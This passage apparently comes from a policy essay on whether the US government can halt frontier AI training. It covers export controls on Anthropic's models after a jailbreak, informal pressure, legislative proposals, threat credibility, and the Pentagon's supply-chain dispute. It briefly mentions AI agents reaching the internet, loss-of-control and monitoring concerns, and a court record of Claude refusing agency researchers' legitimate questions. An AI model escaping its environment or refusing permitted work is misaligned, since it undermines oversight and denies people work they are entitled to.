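The administration called the directive a national security measure and denied any link to its other disputes with Anthropic. Some officials had already worried that people might use Mythos to attack critical infrastructure such as the financial system. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, weakened the denial by writing that the episode proved his department was right to throw the company out. The directive also did not apply to OpenAI, whose models had shown comparable abilities, and US agencies kept using Anthropic's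 most advanced models.

Cybersecurity specialists doubted that the order would make anyone safer. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told The Irish Times that export control was "very poorly suited to what they are trying to do". The order cut off allied governments just when they needed the models for defence. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, argued that the kind of information Fable had revealed was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

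#### How the shutdown ended

Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington over the weekend and met officials on Monday 15 June. The officials said that Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Zvi thought this impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to recognise its flaws. But security experts who spoke to The Irish Times expected a fix for this sort of problem to take weeks, with no guarantee that others would not appear.

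On the seventh day, Zvi put the chance of the shutdown ending by 1 July at slightly under 50%. The Center for American Progress noted that the shutdown lasted for weeks, but by 9 November Anthropic was again releasing models in both lines.

Anthropic had good reason to comply first and argue afterwards. Wilfully breaking the export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers, but not that their decision was unreasonable. *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation*, from the newsletter Programmable Mutter, treats this kind of discretion as the main problem. It notes that the Biden administration had also wanted to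 use export controls to govern access to AI around the world, so the tool was available to a successor with other aims.

### Could the bar on foreign employees have stopped training?

The June directive concerned deployed models and did not mention training runs. Anthropic could continue developing new models with its remaining tools. But the bar on foreign employees came closer to interfering with training than any other publicly known federal action toward a developer in 2026.

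Albergotti (2026) reasoned in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if the directive was real policy rather than retribution, other developers would face the same restrictions. Frontier development might then become unprofitable, and perhaps illegal, because every leading company has so many foreigners working on these models.

That conclusion depends on extending the order in two ways. First, it would have to cover unreleased models as well as the two it named. A foreign engineer who could not use Fable 5 could still write code for its successor, provided the successor was not itself subject to controls. Losing Fable would slow the engineer down, since Anthropic relies on its models for most of its programming, but older models remained available. But if Anthropic wanted to give Fable or Mythos more reinforcement learning, it would probably have had to keep foreign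 staff away from the checkpoints.

Officials would also have to apply the wider order to more than one company to produce the industry-wide effect that Albergotti described. They could build on the long-standing rule on "deemed exports", under which showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. That rule exempts permanent residents, but the June directive, as Anthropic described it, covered "any foreign national". The difference could matter a great deal to a company whose senior researchers hold green cards.

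Even a broad bar on foreign staff would not by itself stop a training run, because software runs most of the job and American staff could monitor it. Whether the run could continue would depend on how many of the people who understood it could still work on it. A developer might manage for a few days and then fail to repair a fault that its foreign engineers would have recognised at once. The bar would also be an oddly indirect safety measure, since it would remove experienced people from a dangerous run without making the model any safer.

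Barring foreign staff from working with controlled technology would be a powerful threat. The Commerce Department can license particular foreigners to do such work, so officials could impose the bar and then offer licences to a developer that agreed to pause its training run. Most of the barred staff would return to work as soon as the company complied, so the government could lift the penalty as easily as it imposed it. A judge might ask what a domestic safety dispute had to do with exports, but the limits on judicial review would make that question harder to raise.

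### Threats outside any statute

Officials sometimes apply informal pressure instead of issuing an order, a practice often called jawboning. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* defines the danger as governments threatening to regulate AI companies or withhold benefits from them to make them change their models. A dispute in spring 2026 concerned access to a finished model rather than a training run. Anthropic wanted to let more companies use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, but the White House refused, and Anthropic obeyed. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi doubted that the White House had the legal authority to refuse but thought it would have been unwise to test that.

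The legal scholar Tim Wu defended informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). Agencies normally make policy by writing rules or deciding individual cases. Wu argued that warnings, letters and public statements can work better when an industry is changing quickly and nobody yet knows what the problem is. A formal rule takes years to write and may make a mistake hard to undo, whereas officials can withdraw a warning when they learn more. He thought informal threats were a poor choice for mature industries, where the facts are clearer and companies need stable rules.

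Frontier AI seems to fit Wu's description. An official who sees a worrying test result in the third week of a run has no time to write a rule, and might be wrong about the danger. A warning that the agency will act unless the developer isolates the run could get a useful result within days. But Wu was writing about agencies that could follow a threat with a formal rule. No agency has a clear power to regulate training, so officials in Washington usually threaten some unrelated harm, such as the loss of a contract. The developer then cannot argue about the run before the body that will decide its punishment.

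Jerry Brito's reply to Wu, *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), objects that threats let officials avoid the public comment, written reasons and judicial review that come with formal decisions. Threats may even let an agency control matters Congress never gave it authority over. Courts usually review an agency's final decision, and a phone call that persuades a company to give way may never produce one. The policy analyst Neil Chilson made a similar complaint about the White House's refusal over Mythos. According to Zvi, he thought arbitrary, informal decisions could be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected insiders.

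The Supreme Court set a limit on such threats in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing insurers to cut ties with it, partly by suggesting that she would go easier on their other violations if they did. The court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade others to shun the speaker, but they may not threaten those others in order to punish or suppress the speech.

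The justices distinguished persuasion from coercion by considering the official's words and tone, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. Even a friendly call from the department that had just shut down a competitor's models could look coercive on several of these grounds.

The case would help a developer most if officials were punishing it for something it had said, for example by pressing the owner of a data centre to drop it because it had criticised the president. That is close to what the gun-rights group alleged. If officials pressed the owner because the developer's agents were breaking into other people's computers, the developer would first have to show that the training run, or the model it produced, counted as protected speech. American courts have not settled whether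 either does.

Unlawful pressure can also be hard to prove. Weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court dismissed *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case over federal pressure on social media companies, because the plaintiffs had not adequately traced their injuries to particular officials. A developer that receives a call directly would find this easier to show than the users in that case did, but a data-centre owner may prefer not to testify against a regulator. Even if a claim succeeds, the official may not have to pay damages. After *Vullo* returned to a lower court, that court held in 2025 that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The law does limit informal threats, but it protects a developer's right to speak much better than its freedom to train models.

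### Proposals for a standing power

The events of June persuaded several commentators that Congress should replace improvised orders with a settled procedure. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) treated the directive as evidence that a more stable system was needed. The administration later adopted a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, Conner (2026) noted in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. A developer planning a training run under such a framework cannot tell what would lead the government to act against it.

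#### From blocking release to blocking training

Anthropic had proposed a power to block models shortly before it suffered from an improvised one. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator must approve before they carry passengers. An outside examiner would test any model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers:

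- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted the law to confine this power to those four dangers and to guard against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework issued with the essay, also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

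All of this would have left training largely alone. By the end of November Amodei wanted more. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes its five principles as "an early outline" of legislation, as Amodei put it. They would affect a model at several stages:

| Stage | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Before training or internal use | The developer assesses the risks |
| Once there is a model to test | A government agency or a licensed outside body tests it |
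| Throughout | Outside evaluators work inside the company |
| Before the model helps to build its successor | The developer waits 60 to 90 days |
| When a model reaches a capability threshold | The government blocks further training or release unless safety has kept up |

The last rule would give officials the power that current law does not. WPXI reports that Amodei called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* describes this as authority to halt development of any model that has become too powerful to contain easily.

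Under a statute along these lines, officials would not need to threaten a developer's contracts or foreign staff to obtain a hold, and the developer could learn in advance what it had to do to end one. Its rivals would face the same rule, so complying would put it at less of a disadvantage. Amodei and Zvi both want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and both would keep companies liable for harm even when they had obeyed the law. A developer could therefore satisfy the federal agency and still face action from a state such as Florida or California.

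#### What a waiting period would do

The 60- to 90-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. It would give people time to study a new model before it helped design the next. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod slowing a nuclear reaction. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety work.

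The effect depends on how much faster the new model makes research. Let T be the time it would take to develop the next model without the new one's help, k the factor by which the new model speeds up the work, and W the wait. If work continues at the old speed during the wait, the next model takes

W + (T − W) ÷ k

The table assumes that T is 26 weeks.

| Wait | Development time if research goes twice as fast | Development time if research goes ten times as fast |
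|---|---|---|
| None | 13 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 14 days | 14 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| 60 days | 17.3 weeks | 10.3 weeks |
| 90 days | 19.4 weeks | 14.2 weeks |

The wait causes a longer delay when the new model speeds up research more, which is also when the danger is greatest. A 90-day wait would add about six weeks if the model doubled the speed of research, and more than 11 weeks if it made research ten times as fast. A developer could complete at most about four generations of models a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait, however capable the models became.

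Critics can cite the same figures, since in the last row the developer still finishes the next model in little more than half the original time. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The rule also requires someone to decide when a model is "helping". For example, a developer might use an older model for research while the new one writes the older model's instructions.

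#### OpenAI's response

In September, Altman said he would welcome federal safety requirements that applied uniformly to the most advanced models. He added that slowing down did not mean stopping, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* (in Greek). Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They argued that society should set limits on how far AI may surpass people, and could relax them later. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

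Under OpenAI's plan, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a capability limit. For the first limit, the test would focus on whether people could still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The plan resembles Amodei's last principle, but OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to the Greek publication InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI described a standard that companies might agree on, without the power Amodei wanted officials to have over a company that disagreed.

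#### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The pause would apply to the whole industry, so no official would have to single out a training run, but lawmakers would still need to define "advanced".

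An industry draft from October took nearly the opposite approach. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says it would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. An official worried about a model halfway through training would have struggled to meet that test, because the harm might be months away.

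Three other bills had a better chance of passing, and lawmakers were negotiating to include them in defence legislation due by the end of 2026. Amodei supports all three. They would tighten export restrictions on chips and related technology, but would not give anyone power over a domestic training run. Large Democratic gains in the midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. But President Trump could veto a bill that let officials stop training, and he has repeatedly opposed slowing AI down.

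### Objections to a power over training

#### Capture

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Even if they are sincere, audits and risk reports could shut out smaller rivals, as the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam warned.

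Lawmakers can reduce that burden by applying the rules only to very large training runs or companies with high revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them, perhaps because customers and investors ask them to meet the same standards. A power to halt frontier training runs would still mainly affect the few companies that can afford them.

Bullock's fear is almost the reverse of Sacks's. He praises Amodei's essay but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, the October draft, which contained none of the essay's sensible ideas. In his view, the company wants to develop self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible. If he is right, Anthropic has been seeking weak rules, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush competitors under strict ones. Both critics could be partly right if the company wanted rules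 that burden others but barely affect itself. The way to find out is to write the strong bill, as Bullock suggests, and see whether Anthropic supports it.

#### Arbitrary use

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei proposed many ways to control AI but none to control the officials who would have the power to halt it. This worry is understandable given the June directive, in which a small group of people acted on a report the public could not see, against a company the administration was already fighting. Homeland Security News Wire objected to the closed-door process as much as to the decision.

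The same episode can be an argument for a statute. If the law had required officials to give written reasons and apply one test to every developer, they could not easily have shut down Fable for finding flaws that GPT-5.5 could also find without also restricting GPT-5.5. A time limit on the shutdown would have forced them to reconsider, and a judge could have checked whether the danger was one of the four that Congress had named.

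A training run could finish before a hearing, so any workable law would probably let officials impose an emergency hold for a few days before having to justify it. An administration determined to punish a company could then impose such holds repeatedly. Congress could limit this by barring a second hold based on the same evidence, though it would have to trust judges to recognise when evidence was really new.

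#### Thresholds that miss the danger

A law that blocks training above a threshold needs a good measure of what a model can do, and computing power is only an indirect one. According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

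Testing the model itself is better, but the tests will miss some dangers. In the earlier example, a test caught 80 per cent of dangerous models. Suppose ten dangerous models come up for approval over several years and the test's errors are independent. The chance of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, believe that regulating models case by case will fail because scientists do not know how to reliably determine what a model might later do. They argue that companies would then continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

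Their objection is strongest against approval that a company can treat as final. It is weaker against a power to stop a run after something has visibly gone wrong, as when OpenAI's agents reached the internet, because officials would not need to predict anything, though they would still need the facts. Zvi doubts that the law can make a company report its risks honestly if it wants to mislead. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another for its own use.

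Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the government prepare for AI emergencies by deciding which agency is responsible for each kind, choosing the warning signs that would activate its plans, and holding regular drills. An agency that had rehearsed a halt would know whom to call at the data centre and what to ask for. Existing law allows this preparation, but for now the agency could only ask the developer to halt or threaten it with some other action.

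## What makes a threat credible

If a developer refuses to halt a training run, the threat has failed, and the government must decide whether to carry it out even though doing so will also hurt the government. The developer knows this, so it has to judge whether officials would follow through.

Three quantities describe the government's choice:

- E is the cost to the government of enforcing the threat.
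- B is the benefit of enforcing it, such as the chance that the developer will give way later.
- F is the value of the reputation that the government would lose by backing down.

The government carries out the threat if

E < B + F

The developer can only estimate these amounts. For the developer, p (the chance that it will suffer the threatened harm H if it refuses) is the chance that this inequality holds multiplied by the chance that the penalty survives any legal challenge.

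A narrow penalty can put more pressure on a developer than a ruinous one, because the government loses less by imposing it. In the table, B + F is $3 billion. The developer knows that figure but not E, and considers every value of E in the range equally likely. We assume for now that no court will interfere.

| Threat | H | Possible values of E | p | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
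| Ban on business with all federal contractors | $40bn | $2bn to $42bn | 2.5% | $1bn |
| Loss of selected contracts | $5bn | $1bn to $5bn | 50% | $2.5bn |

If the developer trusts that complying would end the matter, the smaller threat is enough to get a six-week hold that costs $1.5 billion, but the larger threat, a broad ban, is not. The ban would hurt the government because contractors would have to rebuild products that use the developer's models, and investors might panic. A company that could not survive a $40 billion loss might still give in to the larger threat, even if the chance of the government imposing the ban were only one in 40.

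### Tying hands and sinking costs

A developer learns little from a bare statement that the government is serious, because officials who were bluffing would make it too. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways to make such a statement more convincing. A leader can tie his hands, by doing something that will hurt him later if he backs down, or sink costs, by accepting a loss now that he can't recover whatever happens afterwards. President George H. W. Bush did both after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. He declared publicly that the invasion "will not stand", which would have made a retreat embarrassing, and he sent hundreds of thousands of troops to the Gulf at great expense.

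A president could tie his hands against a developer by announcing the run, the deadline and the penalty in a televised speech, which would raise F. An agency could sink costs by paying to adapt a rival's models to its work before making the demand. It could not recover that money whether or not the government punished the developer, but a government that wasn't serious about the threat would probably not have spent it. The spending would also lower E, because the agency could manage without the developer.

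In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. A leader who cannot retreat without humiliation will fight if the opponent also stands firm. A government that stakes its prestige on halting a run could similarly end up imposing a penalty it would rather avoid.

The political damage a leader suffers by backing down in public is called an audience cost. Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that this cost grows as a confrontation escalates, and that democracies can send clearer signals because voters can remove a leader who retreats. A governor who had campaigned on stopping a training run might lose votes by letting it finish. The target also has an audience, so a chief executive who has told employees and customers that the company will never give way will find it harder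 to do so.

### Triggers, small steps and risk

Congress can make a threat more believable by taking the decision to carry it out away from officials. In 1985 it passed the Pressler Amendment, which cut off most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents at first signed the certificate despite growing evidence of a weapons programme, so the cutoff still depended on their willingness to enforce it. President Bush declined to certify in 1990 and the aid stopped, but Pakistan kept the programme.

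A similar law could suspend a developer's federal contracts as soon as an independent examiner reported that a run had continued during a hold. The developer could no longer hope that officials would back down, but officials also could not delay the penalty even if the developer was a day away from complying.

A government can also begin with a step so small that nobody doubts the government will take it. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy first sent ships to block further weapons deliveries and kept an air strike in reserve. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then had to decide whether to challenge the blockade. Officials who suspended a developer's contracts one at a time would likewise risk little at each step, and after the first few they would lose face by stopping.

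In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a stranger method, "the threat that leaves something to chance". Few people would believe a leader who promised to start a nuclear war on purpose, but a leader can credibly start a confrontation that might get out of hand. During the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

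Officials could create a commercial version of this risk by asking an independent regulator to investigate a developer. If the investigation had a 10 per cent chance of frightening away enough lenders and customers to cost the company $40 billion, the expected loss would be $4 billion, four times that from the deliberate ban in the table. Officials would only have to be willing to make the referral. However, they might be unable to call the regulator off after the developer complied.

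### Do audiences and reputation matter?

Researchers disagree about how much leaders suffer for making empty threats. Michael Tomz tested whether they do with survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Americans read about a president who either stayed out of a dispute or threatened to use force and then backed down. Those who read that the president backed down disapproved of him more.

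Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard were more sceptical in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011). They found that leaders usually avoid making threats so clear that they can't back down, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reported in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that democracies' threats had been no more successful than other governments' threats.

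Defenders of the theory can reply that audience costs are hard to see in the historical record because leaders who would be punished heavily for backing down avoid doing so. The survey experiments avoid this problem, but respondents may soon forget a broken threat in real life, especially one about an AI company's training schedule. Voters are more likely to remember it if the danger later causes harm.

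Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) challenged the belief that a country must carry out its threats for later ones to be believed. Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the opponent's power and its interests in the current dispute, and pay little attention to its past behaviour. He studied how German leaders assessed Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British officials assessed Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over West Berlin and let them pass, but Western officials still took his threats seriously as Soviet power grew.

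*Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study of disputes between states by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, found instead that countries which had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Both findings could be correct if a poor reputation attracts challengers but influences leaders less once a crisis has begun.

If Press is right, F is small, and a government gains little by punishing one developer to impress the others, because each developer will judge a threat by whether officials have a workable penalty and care about the danger at hand. But Press studied rare crises that could have led to war. Frontier developers deal with the same few officials several times a year, so they may learn more from one dispute about how the next will go.

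### What weakens a threat

The government's dependence on a developer's models raises E, especially when the threat is to stop buying them. Agencies can reduce this dependence by keeping a second supplier ready, though moving sensitive work takes time.

Divided authority has a less predictable effect. If one department bans a developer while another signs a contract with it, the developer can reasonably hope that the ban won't last. But a developer facing several uncoordinated agencies may fear that one of them will act rashly.

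The possibility of a successful lawsuit reduces p. In the table, p was 50 per cent for the loss of selected contracts. If the developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a judge will block that penalty before it does any harm, p falls to 25 per cent and the expected loss to $1.25 billion. The developer will then refuse a hold that costs $1.5 billion.

A new president or department head may drop a penalty that takes years to hurt the developer. President Biden's order requiring reports on large training runs lasted 15 months before his successor revoked it. The chance of such a reversal gives the developer a reason to delay, and makes quick penalties more believable than slow ones.

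Selective enforcement, in which officials punish one company for something they tolerate in another, makes a threat less convincing to the companies they spared. It also makes the target wonder about the real reason it was singled out, as Anthropic might have when the June directive left out OpenAI's comparable models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Nearly all of these problems appeared in the Pentagon's attempt to change Anthropic's terms of use. The dispute was about finished models, and no one asked the company to stop a training run. But it is unusually well documented, because the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the demand, the deadline, the threats and much of the private correspondence.

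#### The demand and the two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use were looser for military customers than for commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits on military systems or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

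In autumn 2025, while discussing a new military platform with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

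The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that officials could call the company for an exception. A commander in combat might not have time to call, and the company might refuse.

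In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

#### The deadline and the threats

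On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

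The two threats were hard to reconcile, because carrying out the first would require Hegseth to call Claude a danger to national security and carrying out the second would require him to call it essential. Mentioning the second also showed Anthropic how much the Pentagon wanted to keep the product it was threatening to ban.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3.47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies already relying on it six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that time.

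Hegseth then posted a directive for his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and called the decision final. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards.

#### The harm to Anthropic

The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the penalties meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made this estimate during a lawsuit, but the government did not offer evidence against it.

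Negotiations continued nonetheless. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here," though he had just described the company in a memo as an unacceptable threat to national security. In April White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and news reports cited in the order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

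#### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under each law go to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order and Hegseth's measures on 26 March. In Washington, D.C., a federal appeals court declined to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war.

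In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and stretched a law about covert sabotage to cover an open disagreement over contract terms. She was particularly critical of the evidence. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, though department rules assigned that assessment to its intelligence chief. The government also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

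The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority did not require malice by the supplier. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. It thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate in combat and cost lives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, believed that this law also requires malicious intent.

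The two courts also disagreed about facts. Lin found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose researchers Claude had refused, was using a commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the penalties that he did not object to the operation in question. The appeals court concluded that the penalties resulted from the refused contract term and had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

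#### Where the dispute stands

Lin's injunction still blocks the first designation and the wider measures, but the second designation remains in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government only had to win once. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the second designation as an active requirement. Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but those that use Claude risk disruption.

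On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

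Neither side has softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two refusals in the court record. He said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", but not that it had stopped using Claude altogether.

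### Why the penalty did not produce compliance

The government carried out its main threat within three days, so bluffing does not explain why the threat failed. Anthropic may have doubted that Hegseth would go so far, but it did not change its position when he did. One explanation is that C, the cost of complying, was very high. The company told the court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It had also built much of its reputation with employees and customers on safety, and Amodei's public refusal made a later retreat more embarrassing.

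Anthropic had already offered to accept the loss of the contract itself. By the third quarter of 2026 it was earning the contract's full $200 million in little more than a day. The frightening part of the threat was Hegseth's order to defence contractors, many of which are large companies with plenty of civilian business. But that order had no legal basis, and a judge suspended it within a month. Of the penalties in the earlier table, Hegseth threatened the ruinous one but for the most part could make only the narrow one last.

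Acting as soon as a deadline passes, or even before it, is a good way to convince other companies that the next deadline will be real. But it also left the department no time to prepare the findings that the law required. Hegseth's post and Michael's late memo became some of the best evidence against the government in California, though the appeals court treated the skipped procedure as a harmless error. The department's threat on 24 February would have been stronger if it had quietly completed the paperwork first.

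The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also weakened the penalty. Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security while requiring it to serve the military for up to six more months, and the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. More than six months after the ban, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) still described the move to other suppliers as unfinished. The White House's interest in Mythos gave the company another reason to expect that some part of the government would keep working with it.

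It is also unclear whether giving in would have helped. The government told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped the penalties by accepting the terms on 27 February. Michael's friendly email of 4 March suggests that a deal was still possible, but Hegseth had already announced a "final" decision, and the company could not tell which of them spoke for the government.

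Punishing Anthropic may have done more to influence other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI said the penalties would discourage open debate about AI's risks. That is some evidence that F was worth something to the government. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is weaker evidence, because Hegseth had said before the government penalized Anthropic that other suppliers had not raised Anthropic's concerns.

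#### What this means for a demand to halt training

A company that refused to change its terms of use under government pressure might well agree to halt or change a training run. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to permit, perhaps indefinitely, uses the company considered wrong. A hold for safety testing is temporary and closer to what Anthropic says it believes. In June, less than four months after the Pentagon's ban, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company complied the same day. That order rested on a statute with criminal penalties, and Anthropic could obey it without giving up a principle.

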